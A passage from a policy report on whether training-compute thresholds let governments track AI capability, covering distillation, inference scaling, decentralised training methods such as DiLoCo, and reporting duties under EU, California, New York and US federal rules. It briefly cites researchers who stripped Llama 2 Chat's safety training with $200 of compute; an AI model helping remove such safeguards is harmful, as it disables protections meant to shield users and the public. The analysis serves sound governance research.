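The argument also depends on frontier models continuing to need more compute. Sastry and colleagues expected each new generation to need more, even as older abilities came to need less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that training compute for the most compute-intensive models is growing about fivefold a year and that the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that. If leading developers can keep improving their models without larger training runs,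 officials could still see who has the most chips, but this would tell them less about who has the best model.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage will shrink even if they keep spending more. Their "meek" developer always spends $1,000 on training, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP at the start. The leader also starts at $1,000 but spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both benefit equally from cheaper hardware, at 1.4-fold a year, and from better algorithms, at 2.8-fold a year, a rate that comes from the 2024 estimate. The loss of both models follows the scaling law

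$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

so the gap between them after *t* years is

$$\Delta L(t) = 1070\left[(3.92^t C_0)^{-0.155} - (14^t C_0)^{-0.155}\right]$$

The yearly growth factor is 3.92 from hardware and algorithms together, and 14 when the leader's growing budget is included. The gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, when the leader spends 70 times as much as the meek developer. After ten years the leader spends roughly $340 million, but the gap is down to 0.09. It shrinks because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last, and neither model's loss can fall below 1.7.

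The result depends heavily on both developers having the same algorithms. That is roughly true of published methods, but leading companies keep many of their best ones private. Later work on the origin of algorithmic progress, which shares three authors with *Meek Models*, suggests that small training runs benefit much less from the same methods than large ones do. If the meek developer's algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year while the leader's improve 2.8-fold, the gap after ten years is about 0.25 instead of 0.09.

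It is also unclear how much a small gap in loss matters. On OpenAI's test data, the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was only about 0.08, yet most users would not call those models equivalent. The two sets of losses come from different text, so the comparison is loose. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson accept that small differences could be decisive where AI systems compete, such as in games. Their model covers systems that learn to predict a fixed body of text, and they are unsure whether it applies to reinforcement learning or to models trained on their own output. Much of the recent progress has come from those methods.

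The evidence is mixed. On a public leaderboard, the best models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had nearly caught up with the best models at any price. This fits the argument that someone with a fixed budget who only runs models catches up much sooner than someone who has to train them. For training, the number of parameters had to serve as a rough substitute for compute, and the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

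*Meek Models* and the paper by Pilz and colleagues agree that today's abilities will spread beyond the organisations that officials can easily watch. They disagree about whether the abilities that only large developers still have will be important. *Meek Models* describes the period of large differences in ability as a "governance window", when rules can concentrate on a few organisations, and concludes that limits on compute may not be enough after it closes.

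### Abilities that training compute doesn't record

Developers can also gain abilities that their own training compute barely reflects, for example through distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT model with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. But it also depended on the compute Google had already used to train BERT. Epoch AI notes that analysts typically count only the smaller model's compute, which makes a distilled model look far more efficient than it is.

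A developer that distils a rival's model through its public service may use very little compute of its own. For example, training a model with 32 billion active parameters on 10 million collected answers of 2,000 tokens each would take about 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP by the 6ND approximation, or roughly $10,000 of chip time at the prices Denain and Wu assumed. Officials watching for large training runs would have no reason to notice, though the company whose model answered the questions might. Distillation does less to hide progress at the frontier, since it mostly transfers abilities that some larger model already has.

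Fine-tuning an open-weight model creates a similar accounting problem. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single chip. If officials count only the compute the researchers added, the resulting model looks trivial. If they also count the compute Meta used for pretraining, the model looks like the work of a large laboratory, and so do thousands of hobby projects built on the same weights. Officials can learn little from either figure about what the person who did the fine-tuning can do.

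Ansari (2026) adds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the American, European and British systems have all relied on developers' own figures. None has an independent technical way to check whether a figure is correct, or whether a developer has stayed under a limit through distillation, fine-tuning or splitting a training run across several sites.

Longer inference also weakens the link between ability and training compute. A model can produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers at once, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if the model uses more compute at inference. Compute thresholds in current rules don't count this extra compute.

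Whether officials could notice the extra inference depends on how many questions the model answers. At 2*N* FLOP per token, a model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 100,000 tokens per answer instead of 1,000 uses about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per answer. A popular service would reach 10²⁶ FLOP after five billion answers and would need large data centres. A criminal group with ten thousand questions would use 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a single chip can do in ten days. *The Closing Window* makes the more hopeful point that if a dangerous ability needs a great deal of inference, it may be practical only on large clusters that a government already monitors.

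Some specialised models never needed much compute. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human expert, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of GPT-4's total. Sastry and colleagues therefore thought that monitoring compute suited general-purpose models best, and that governments would need other methods for narrow models that could help someone design a pathogen.

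### How much compute it takes to invent better methods

Even if officials can't see every use of a better algorithm, they might hope to see its invention, since researchers need chips for their experiments. To find out how many, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions of the two models. For each innovation, he used the original paper to calculate the total FLOP for all the models the researchers trained and the combined speed of their chips.

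Many of the innovations took very little compute to develop by today's standards. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One modern AI chip could repeat them in about two days. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible FLOP because they do the same calculation more efficiently, so developers can check the result without training a whole model. Some of these nine still need many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many chips, took almost no FLOP to develop but used hardware with a combined speed of 50,000 teraFLOP per second, about that of 50 Nvidia H100 chips.

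Barnett then considered two strict hypothetical limits on the compute researchers could use. One allowed no more FLOP than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and the other no more than eight H100s. Each would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He concluded that limits on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls probably leave rival countries with enough chips to keep developing new algorithms. It follows that a government watching for large clusters would have missed much of the research behind two of the best open models of 2024.

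The study probably understates how much compute researchers used. It counts the experiments in the published papers but not failed attempts or later tests of whether a method still helps in a large model. Gundlach and Fogelson's results suggest that these tests matter, since the most valuable methods show their full benefit only at scale. But researchers with fewer chips would probably have used them more carefully, so the inventions may have required less compute than the published experiments used. The study also leaves out post-training.

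Among algorithmic innovations that took more than negligible FLOP to develop, the total FLOP used rose 2.53-fold a year and the speed of the hardware rose 2.14-fold. The compute a dollar buys rose only 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. A cluster of that size is expensive and draws more than a megawatt, so officials would have a better chance of finding it.

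All 36 innovations are in the study because someone published them and Meta or DeepSeek reported using them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep many of their newer methods private, so officials would not find those in the published literature. If those methods also took as little compute to develop as half of the ones on Barnett's list, officials would not detect them by counting chips either.

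## How training across many sites affects detection

Officials usually search for large training runs by looking for large buildings, because ordinary training needs its chips close together. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and uses its share of a batch of data to calculate a gradient, a list of numbers showing how each parameter should change. The groups then average their gradients and make the same change to every copy before starting the next batch, so one slow connection keeps all the other chips waiting.

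Servers in the same data centre can exchange tens of gigabytes a second. Internet connections carry hundreds of megabits a second, roughly a thousand times less (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 in the ordinary way over home connections would take about 5,000 years, because the chips would need eight days to exchange each of some 235,000 updates.

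### The DiLoCo algorithm

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method that needs much less communication. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, start with a shared model $\theta^{(t-1)}$ and give a complete copy to each of *k* sites. Each site trains its copy for *H* steps on its own part of the data, without contacting the others, and ends up with a slightly different model, $\theta_i^{(t)}$. The sites then work out how far each copy has moved and average the differences:

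$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_i^{(t)}\right)$$

A second, "outer" optimiser uses this average to update the shared model:

$$\theta^{(t)} = \text{OuterOpt}\left(\theta^{(t-1)}, \Delta^{(t)}\right)$$

Every site copies the result and the cycle starts again. The simplest outer optimiser would replace the shared model with the average of the copies. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which also carries over part of the earlier rounds' updates.

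The saving comes from the *H* steps without contact. If a model has *N* parameters of 32 bits each and a step takes *s* seconds, each site has to send, on average,

$$\text{bits per second} = \frac{32N}{H s}$$

Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters and each training step takes 10 seconds. If the sites exchange updates at every step, each has to send an average of 32 gigabits a second. If they exchange updates every 500 steps, the average falls to 64 megabits a second, about Epoch AI's figure for a typical home upload speed.

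But each exchange is still as large as before. At 64 megabits a second, it would take 83 minutes, as long as the 500 steps, so sites that stopped training to communicate would be idle half the time. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, avoids this by sending the model in pieces while training continues.

Training across many sites reduces quality only modestly, at least in small models. Douillard and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model at eight simulated sites that exchanged updates every 500 steps. Its perplexity (*e* to the power of the loss, so lower is better) was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same compute and time. Ordinary training with smaller batches reached 14.72 with the same compute but took eight times as long. Perplexity was 2.9% worse when the sites exchanged updates every 1,000 steps than when they did so every 50.

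Training across more sites also produces a worse model, though the effect is smaller for larger models. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) reports results for eight copies of a model with an exchange every 30 steps. The loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for a model of 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher for one of 2.4 billion. Even small differences in loss can take a lot of compute to make up. Epoch AI calculates from these results that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If the same pattern held for 10,000 sites, they would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre, but nobody has tested anything close to that many.

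Google has kept developing the method. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2–5 gigabits a second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the new version needed 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for ordinary training. Models trained with it scored 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, while ordinarily trained models scored 64.4%.

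### One company with several data centres

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points out that policy debates often confuse two very different situations. In one, a large company links several of its own data centres. In the other, the only one the paper calls "decentralised", volunteers and small firms pool chips that no single party owns. Both rely on some of the same technical advances, but a government would have much more trouble keeping track of decentralised training.

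Large companies spread training over several sites mainly because no single site has enough electricity. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, as Google did Gemini 1.5, but neither has published how far apart the sites were. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes two of the company's "Fairwater" data centres in different states that can work on the same training job. Microsoft has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated optical fibre to connect such sites.

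Companies with that much fibre may not need DiLoCo. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites next to existing American gas power plants, connected by 4,800 km of fibre. The sites exchange gradients at every step, as in ordinary training. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

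The 23 sites would be hard to miss, since even the smallest would draw 300 megawatts. An official who judged each building separately would underestimate the training run, but could avoid this by adding up each owner's chips. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say that only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for frontier models, even across several locations. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and the firms that rent out computing power already know who their large customers are.

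Transformer also says officials could easily track the fibre between sites, because laying it requires large construction projects. Fibre now looks less dependable as evidence, and buildings and power supplies are probably better. Microsoft built some of its network from cables it had acquired years earlier, and Douillard notes that existing connections between data centres can supply the 2–5 gigabits a second that Google's 12-billion-parameter model needed.

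### Volunteers and small firms

The best-known public runs on scattered chips are tiny by comparison. The table gives their training compute by the 6*ND* approximation.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Not given here |
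| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 17 groups of at least eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer chips |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100s |

Several developers have claimed the largest run, partly because they measure size differently. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, counts parameters, but his company stopped the run after about two days to save money, having used less than 1/700 of Covenant-72B's compute. 0G Labs (2026) claims the record for a 107-billion-parameter model, which it trained with technology developed with China Mobile. Total compute is a more useful measure for a government interested in what a model can do, and Covenant-72B used the most compute of any run in the table.

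*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that anyone with suitable hardware could join. The run used a successor to DiLoCo in which participants exchange updates every 30 steps but send only the 64 largest changes from each block of 4,096, rounded to two bits. Each participant keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to the next update. The compression makes each exchange more than 146 times smaller. Because exchanges are also less frequent, total traffic is over 4,000 times lower than if participants sent everything at every step. The chips trained for 20 minutes at a time, then waited about 70 seconds for the exchange.

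Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Consilience scored 24.2%, about what a model would get by guessing. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) thought Covenant-72B would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

Each participant in Covenant-72B had to hold the whole model, which required a server that Cruz estimates costs about $50 an hour to rent. The company Pluralis divided its model into seven stages, so that a home computer could hold one stage and pass its results to the next. Avraham and colleagues report that the run lasted 40 days, during which machines joined and left 1,276 times in all. For the same computing power, it processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional cluster would have.

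### The distance to the frontier

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as Grok 4. But they were growing faster, at about 20-fold a year since 2020 compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, the time until they met would be

$$t = \frac{\ln(\text{gap})}{\ln(20/5)}$$

A gap of exactly 1,000 gives five years. Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half.

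Growth seems to have slowed since then. Epoch AI placed the largest runs of the time between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and none of the 2026 runs in the table exceeds that range. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still puts growth in frontier training compute at fivefold a year. But some leading models are closer in compute to these runs than that rate suggests. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold only about 200 times Covenant-72B's total.

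Epoch AI thinks the technical problems are solvable and that gathering enough chips would be harder. The largest precedent is Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak it could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly enough to train the leading models of 2023 and 2024, though Kryś and colleagues caution that AI training is a very different kind of work. Bitcoin miners have spent about $30 billion on equipment. The same money would buy enough AI chips for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The mining machines would be no use for AI training, but the spending shows how much money a decentralised network can attract when it pays its members. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised projects are unlikely to catch up this decade.

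### What a government could miss

So far, decentralised projects have been easy to find because they want recruits and publicity. Pluralis runs a public dashboard, and Covenant AI released partly trained versions of its model. Officials would have more trouble finding out who took part. Lidin and colleagues used a public blockchain to count at least 70 participants, but it lists account numbers, which can change hands.

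Officials could still ask some companies about this kind of training. Pluralis approves each machine that joins, and Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through storage run by the American company Cloudflare. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that nobody had built a fully decentralised system, in which the machines coordinate among themselves and admit newcomers without anyone's approval. Several start-ups want to build one. With such a system, a government that discovered a dangerous model might have no company to order to stop the training.

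Pluralis also wants to prevent anyone from extracting the full weights from participants' machines, so that the value of a model stays with the people who trained it. Officials might then be unable to test the finished model on their own servers, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, even if they knew all about the training run.

Kryś and colleagues expect decentralised training to spread advanced abilities to more people and to make large training projects harder to detect. They also warn that a developer could use the same methods to split up a run and stay below a compute threshold, which would be hard to notice unless cloud companies shared information. But they think compute still matters, because the new algorithms reduce the traffic between chips, not the number of chips a model needs, and large companies can adopt any improvement that the volunteers publish. They therefore expect those companies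 to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain useful.

This is compatible with Heim and Pilz's view that the problem is not yet pressing, since they are writing about frontier models. Below the frontier, decentralised pretraining matters less while anyone can download GLM-5.2, which is far better than anything volunteers have trained from scratch. Kryś and colleagues note that decentralised training would become more important if the companies that now release weights stopped.

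Reinforcement learning may affect detection sooner, because much of the work consists of generating answers for the training procedure to score, and the machines that do this need only an occasional copy of the latest weights. Epoch AI describes how the start-up Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-2 on more than 800 machines. It started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, so nobody had to repeat the pretraining. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, though they could not tell whether decentralisation was the cause. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, told Transformer that researchers did not yet understand this kind of training well enough to predict how far it would spread.

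## What developers must report, and which open models fall outside

When officials can't detect a training run from outside, they can require the developer to report it. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that do this, and all three decide who must report mainly by the amount of training compute. The laws therefore cover companies that train very large models from scratch but leave out almost everyone who builds on weights that someone else published.

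### The American order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. A company that was training a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or planned to, had to describe the work to the federal government, explain how it protected the weights and hand over the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

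The order made no exception for open-weight models, but it had little effect on them. Llama 3.1, which took more compute than any other well-known open model of the period, used well under half of the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Trump's order of June 2026 brought back some similar tasks, but companies can choose whether to take part.

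### The EU AI Act

The EU uses two thresholds for training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. By the 6*ND* approximation, a model with a billion parameters reaches this threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a model is as capable as the most advanced ones and therefore poses "systemic risk".

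The provider of an ordinary general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on the model's architecture, training data, compute and energy use. This is the most useful of the information required, but the provider has to give it to the Commission's AI Office only on request. The provider must also give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

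A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. A company planning a very large training run could have to give notice before training begins, earlier than under either of the American state laws. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". It can argue that the model is less capable than the compute suggests, and the Commission decides whether to accept this.

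These duties apply only if the provider places the model on the EU market. Internal use counts if the model is essential to a service for other people or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that a company uses only for its own research may well be exempt.

Developers of open models don't have to prepare documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model. If they are based outside the EU, they don't need to appoint a representative there. To qualify for these exemptions, they must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. They also can't charge for it. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that a developer loses the exemption if it requires payment for commercial use, or if it requires personal data for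 access, except for security purposes. DeepSeek's MIT licence would presumably qualify. Meta's Llama licence probably would not, because the largest companies need Meta's permission to use the model.

Fully open developers must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of training content. The exemption ends at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, above which open and closed developers have the same duties.

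The Commission justifies the exemption partly by the transparency that open models provide. This is a good reason to waive documents on architecture, which anyone can read from the files. But the weights don't reveal how many tokens the developer trained on, so transparency is a weak reason to waive documents on compute and training data. The AI Office needs the token count to check whether an open model is still below 10²⁵ FLOP. A model with Kimi K2's 32 billion active parameters would exceed that threshold after about 52 trillion tokens, and outsiders have to rely on the developer's claim that it used fewer.

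Quite capable open models can stay below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is well below it but did better on most benchmarks than Llama 3.1, which is above it at 3.8 × 10²⁵. The Commission can still designate a model as a systemic risk whatever its compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. To do so, it first has to know how capable the model is, which it can at least find out by testing when the weights are open.

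**Modified models.** Someone who fine-tunes another developer's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original figure is unavailable, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A modifier who exceeds the threshold has to document only the changes and the new data, unless the original model poses a systemic risk. In that case, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models, including notification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

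The one-third rule applies only when a developer modifies another provider's model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that when the original provider trains its own model further, the Commission treats it as the same model, however much compute the training uses. A company could therefore greatly improve its model without having a new one to register, although the extra compute counts toward the 10²⁵ threshold.

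**Developers abroad.** The Act applies to foreign companies that make a model available in the EU, including by offering it for download. But developers of open models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP don't need an EU representative, so the AI Office may have no contact in Europe. It can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but this would not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

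The Commission has been able to investigate and fine providers since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed other parts of the Act, such as the rules for high-risk uses, to 2027 and 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Providers of models put on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, have until August 2027 to make those models comply.

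### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. A frontier developer is "large", and has more duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

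Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model. The report gives the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, but not the model's size or training compute. The developer must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A large frontier developer must publish its procedures for managing catastrophic risk and summarise its risk assessments at each release. It must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models.

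The summaries on internal use are probably the most valuable part of the law for a government tracking frontier AI, since they cover models that nobody outside the company can test. But they only summarize the company's own assessments. State law exempts them from public-records requests, and only officials with a specific need may read them. The state can pass incident reports on to the federal government but doesn't have to.

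The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copied most of this, with the same thresholds for compute and revenue. Governor Hochul signed the law in December 2025 and signed amendments that brought it into line with California's in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws differ mainly in their procedures.

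| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred |
| If lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same |
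| Summaries on internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another schedule the office agrees to |
| Register of large developers | None | Statement of identity, owners and contacts, renewed at least every two years |
| First public statistics on incidents | Due 1 January 2027 | Due 1 January 2028 |

New York's register will show officials which large companies consider themselves covered, but not which models they have or how much compute they used. The Department of Financial Services can issue further rules. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation of the law and $3 million for each later one.

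Neither state exempts open-weight models. Both laws treat a model as deployed once other people may copy or modify it, so a developer that publishes weights must file the same report as one that sells access. But the developer of an open model may have fewer incidents to report, because it must report only those it discovers. If an open model running on someone else's server is involved in an attack, its developer may never find out.

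Models below 10²⁶ FLOP fall outside both laws. California's legislators considered covering some of them, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists their removal among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. SB 53 states that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. It encourages frontier developers to report incidents with their models below the threshold, but neither requires nor encourages reports from companies that have never trained a frontier model. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* notes that the first version of New York's law also covered smaller models distilled from frontier models if the compute cost more than $5 million. The final version does not, which is unfortunate for officials because distilled models need so little compute.

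The threshold may also exclude models from the companies the laws were written for. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If its figure includes all the training that SB 53 counts, those models aren't frontier models under the law, and California cannot require release or incident reports about them. Anthropic may provide the information anyway. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably covers many of them. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

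SB 53's definitions don't depend on where a developer is based. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. On paper, a Chinese open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would qualify if it ran on a server in Manhattan. If its developer earned less than $500 million, the developer would have to file only the short report and incident reports. Neither California nor New York has an obvious way to make a company without American offices comply. New York exempts its accredited universities when they do academic research.

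AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state to enact a law on frontier AI. The federal government has resisted such laws. An executive order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Only Congress or the courts can override the states, and Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, thinks Congress is unlikely to do so soon.

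China also has a new reporting duty, but only its government receives the information. Since 16 October 2026, companies there have had to register before they export any of 40 listed technologies, some of them in AI. Exporting includes licensing a technology abroad or transferring it to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets the register as a way for officials to collect better data before they decide what to restrict. It adds that what counts as an export is less clear for an AI model than for a metal ingot.

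### The voluntary review and the open-weight exception

The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, selects models by ability instead of compute. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides this from classified cyber tests. If the model qualifies, the government can have up to 30 days of early access, and the government and developer together choose which trusted partners get it next. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

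A test of ability can identify a dangerous model that took little compute to train, which the state laws can't do. But the order covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens would not qualify on that ground. The order also can't be read as creating a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks.

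At a White House meeting on 4 August, officials told AI companies that the review would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to Bloomberg's sources in the Straits Times article. Hess reported the next day that American open-weight models were also exempt. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders know of the exemptions only from press reports.

Those reports don't include an official reason for the exemption. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, gave the administration's general view at a conference in Las Vegas. He said it wanted to support American open-source AI, which had a "tremendous role", and that a flexible framework would encourage companies to share information. In his opinion, a regulatory regime would do enormous harm to the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours.

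One practical argument for leaving out Chinese models is that their developers have little reason to hand an unreleased model to the NSA, and American officials can test the weights after release without anyone's help. The argument doesn't work for American companies, which could easily submit an open model before publishing it. By exempting their open models, the government gives up as much as 30 days' notice of a release that nobody can reverse. A developer could also avoid the review by publishing its weights, although few companies would give away their best model just to avoid review.

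Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government may review powerful models before release but objects to the secrecy. She wants officials to publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, so that developers can tell before training ends whether their models will qualify. She also wants releases to go ahead by default if the time for review runs out. She thinks compute is useful for deciding which models to look at, but that officials should also consider later changes to a model and whether its developer will publish the weights. At the time, about 100 organisations had early access to restricted models, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing those organisations.

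De Mooy also points out that an executive order can't force companies to hand over models unless it relies on a power that Congress has already granted, such as the Defense Production Act. Biden's order relied on that act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed a separate regulator, modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers, in which AI companies would have a significant say. It's unclear whether that regulator would examine open models.

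### One small firm's model

Suppose a firm with 12 employees downloads DeepSeek-V3 and fine-tunes it on 2 billion tokens to find security flaws in software. Because the model has 37 billion active parameters, the fine-tuning takes about 4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That costs roughly $1,100 in chip time at the middle of the prices that Denain and Wu assumed. The fine-tuned model is very good at finding flaws, and the firm sells access to it in Europe, California and New York.

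| Regime | What would trigger a duty | Result for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (until January 2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Nothing to report |
| EU AI Act | More than a third of DeepSeek-V3's compute, or 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Not a provider of a new model |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Nothing to report |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Nothing to report |
| Executive Order 14409 | None; the NSA's cyber tests decide which models qualify | May ask for a review |

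The firm isn't close to any of the compute thresholds. To become a provider under the EU's rule, it would have to train on about 4.9 trillion tokens, a third as many as DeepSeek used. If DeepSeek had kept its compute secret, the threshold would fall to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is still 75 times what the firm used. Other EU rules might apply, such as the one requiring a chatbot to identify itself as one, but the AI Office would learn nothing from them about the model's ability to find flaws.

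Even if the firm had started with open weights that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, it would not be a frontier developer under either state's law. Both laws define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute, and the firm hasn't. The fine-tuned version might still count as a frontier model, because both laws include the original training run.

Only the 2026 executive order takes into account what the model can do. If the firm keeps its version closed, it could volunteer it for review, and the NSA might well be interested. If it publishes the weights, the exemption would presumably apply. Either way, the government learns about the model only if the firm reports it voluntarily or someone discovers it after release.

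A larger company has already built a national flagship in this way. Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with some funding from a government programme. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes how the model's configuration files, which were available for people to check, showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3.

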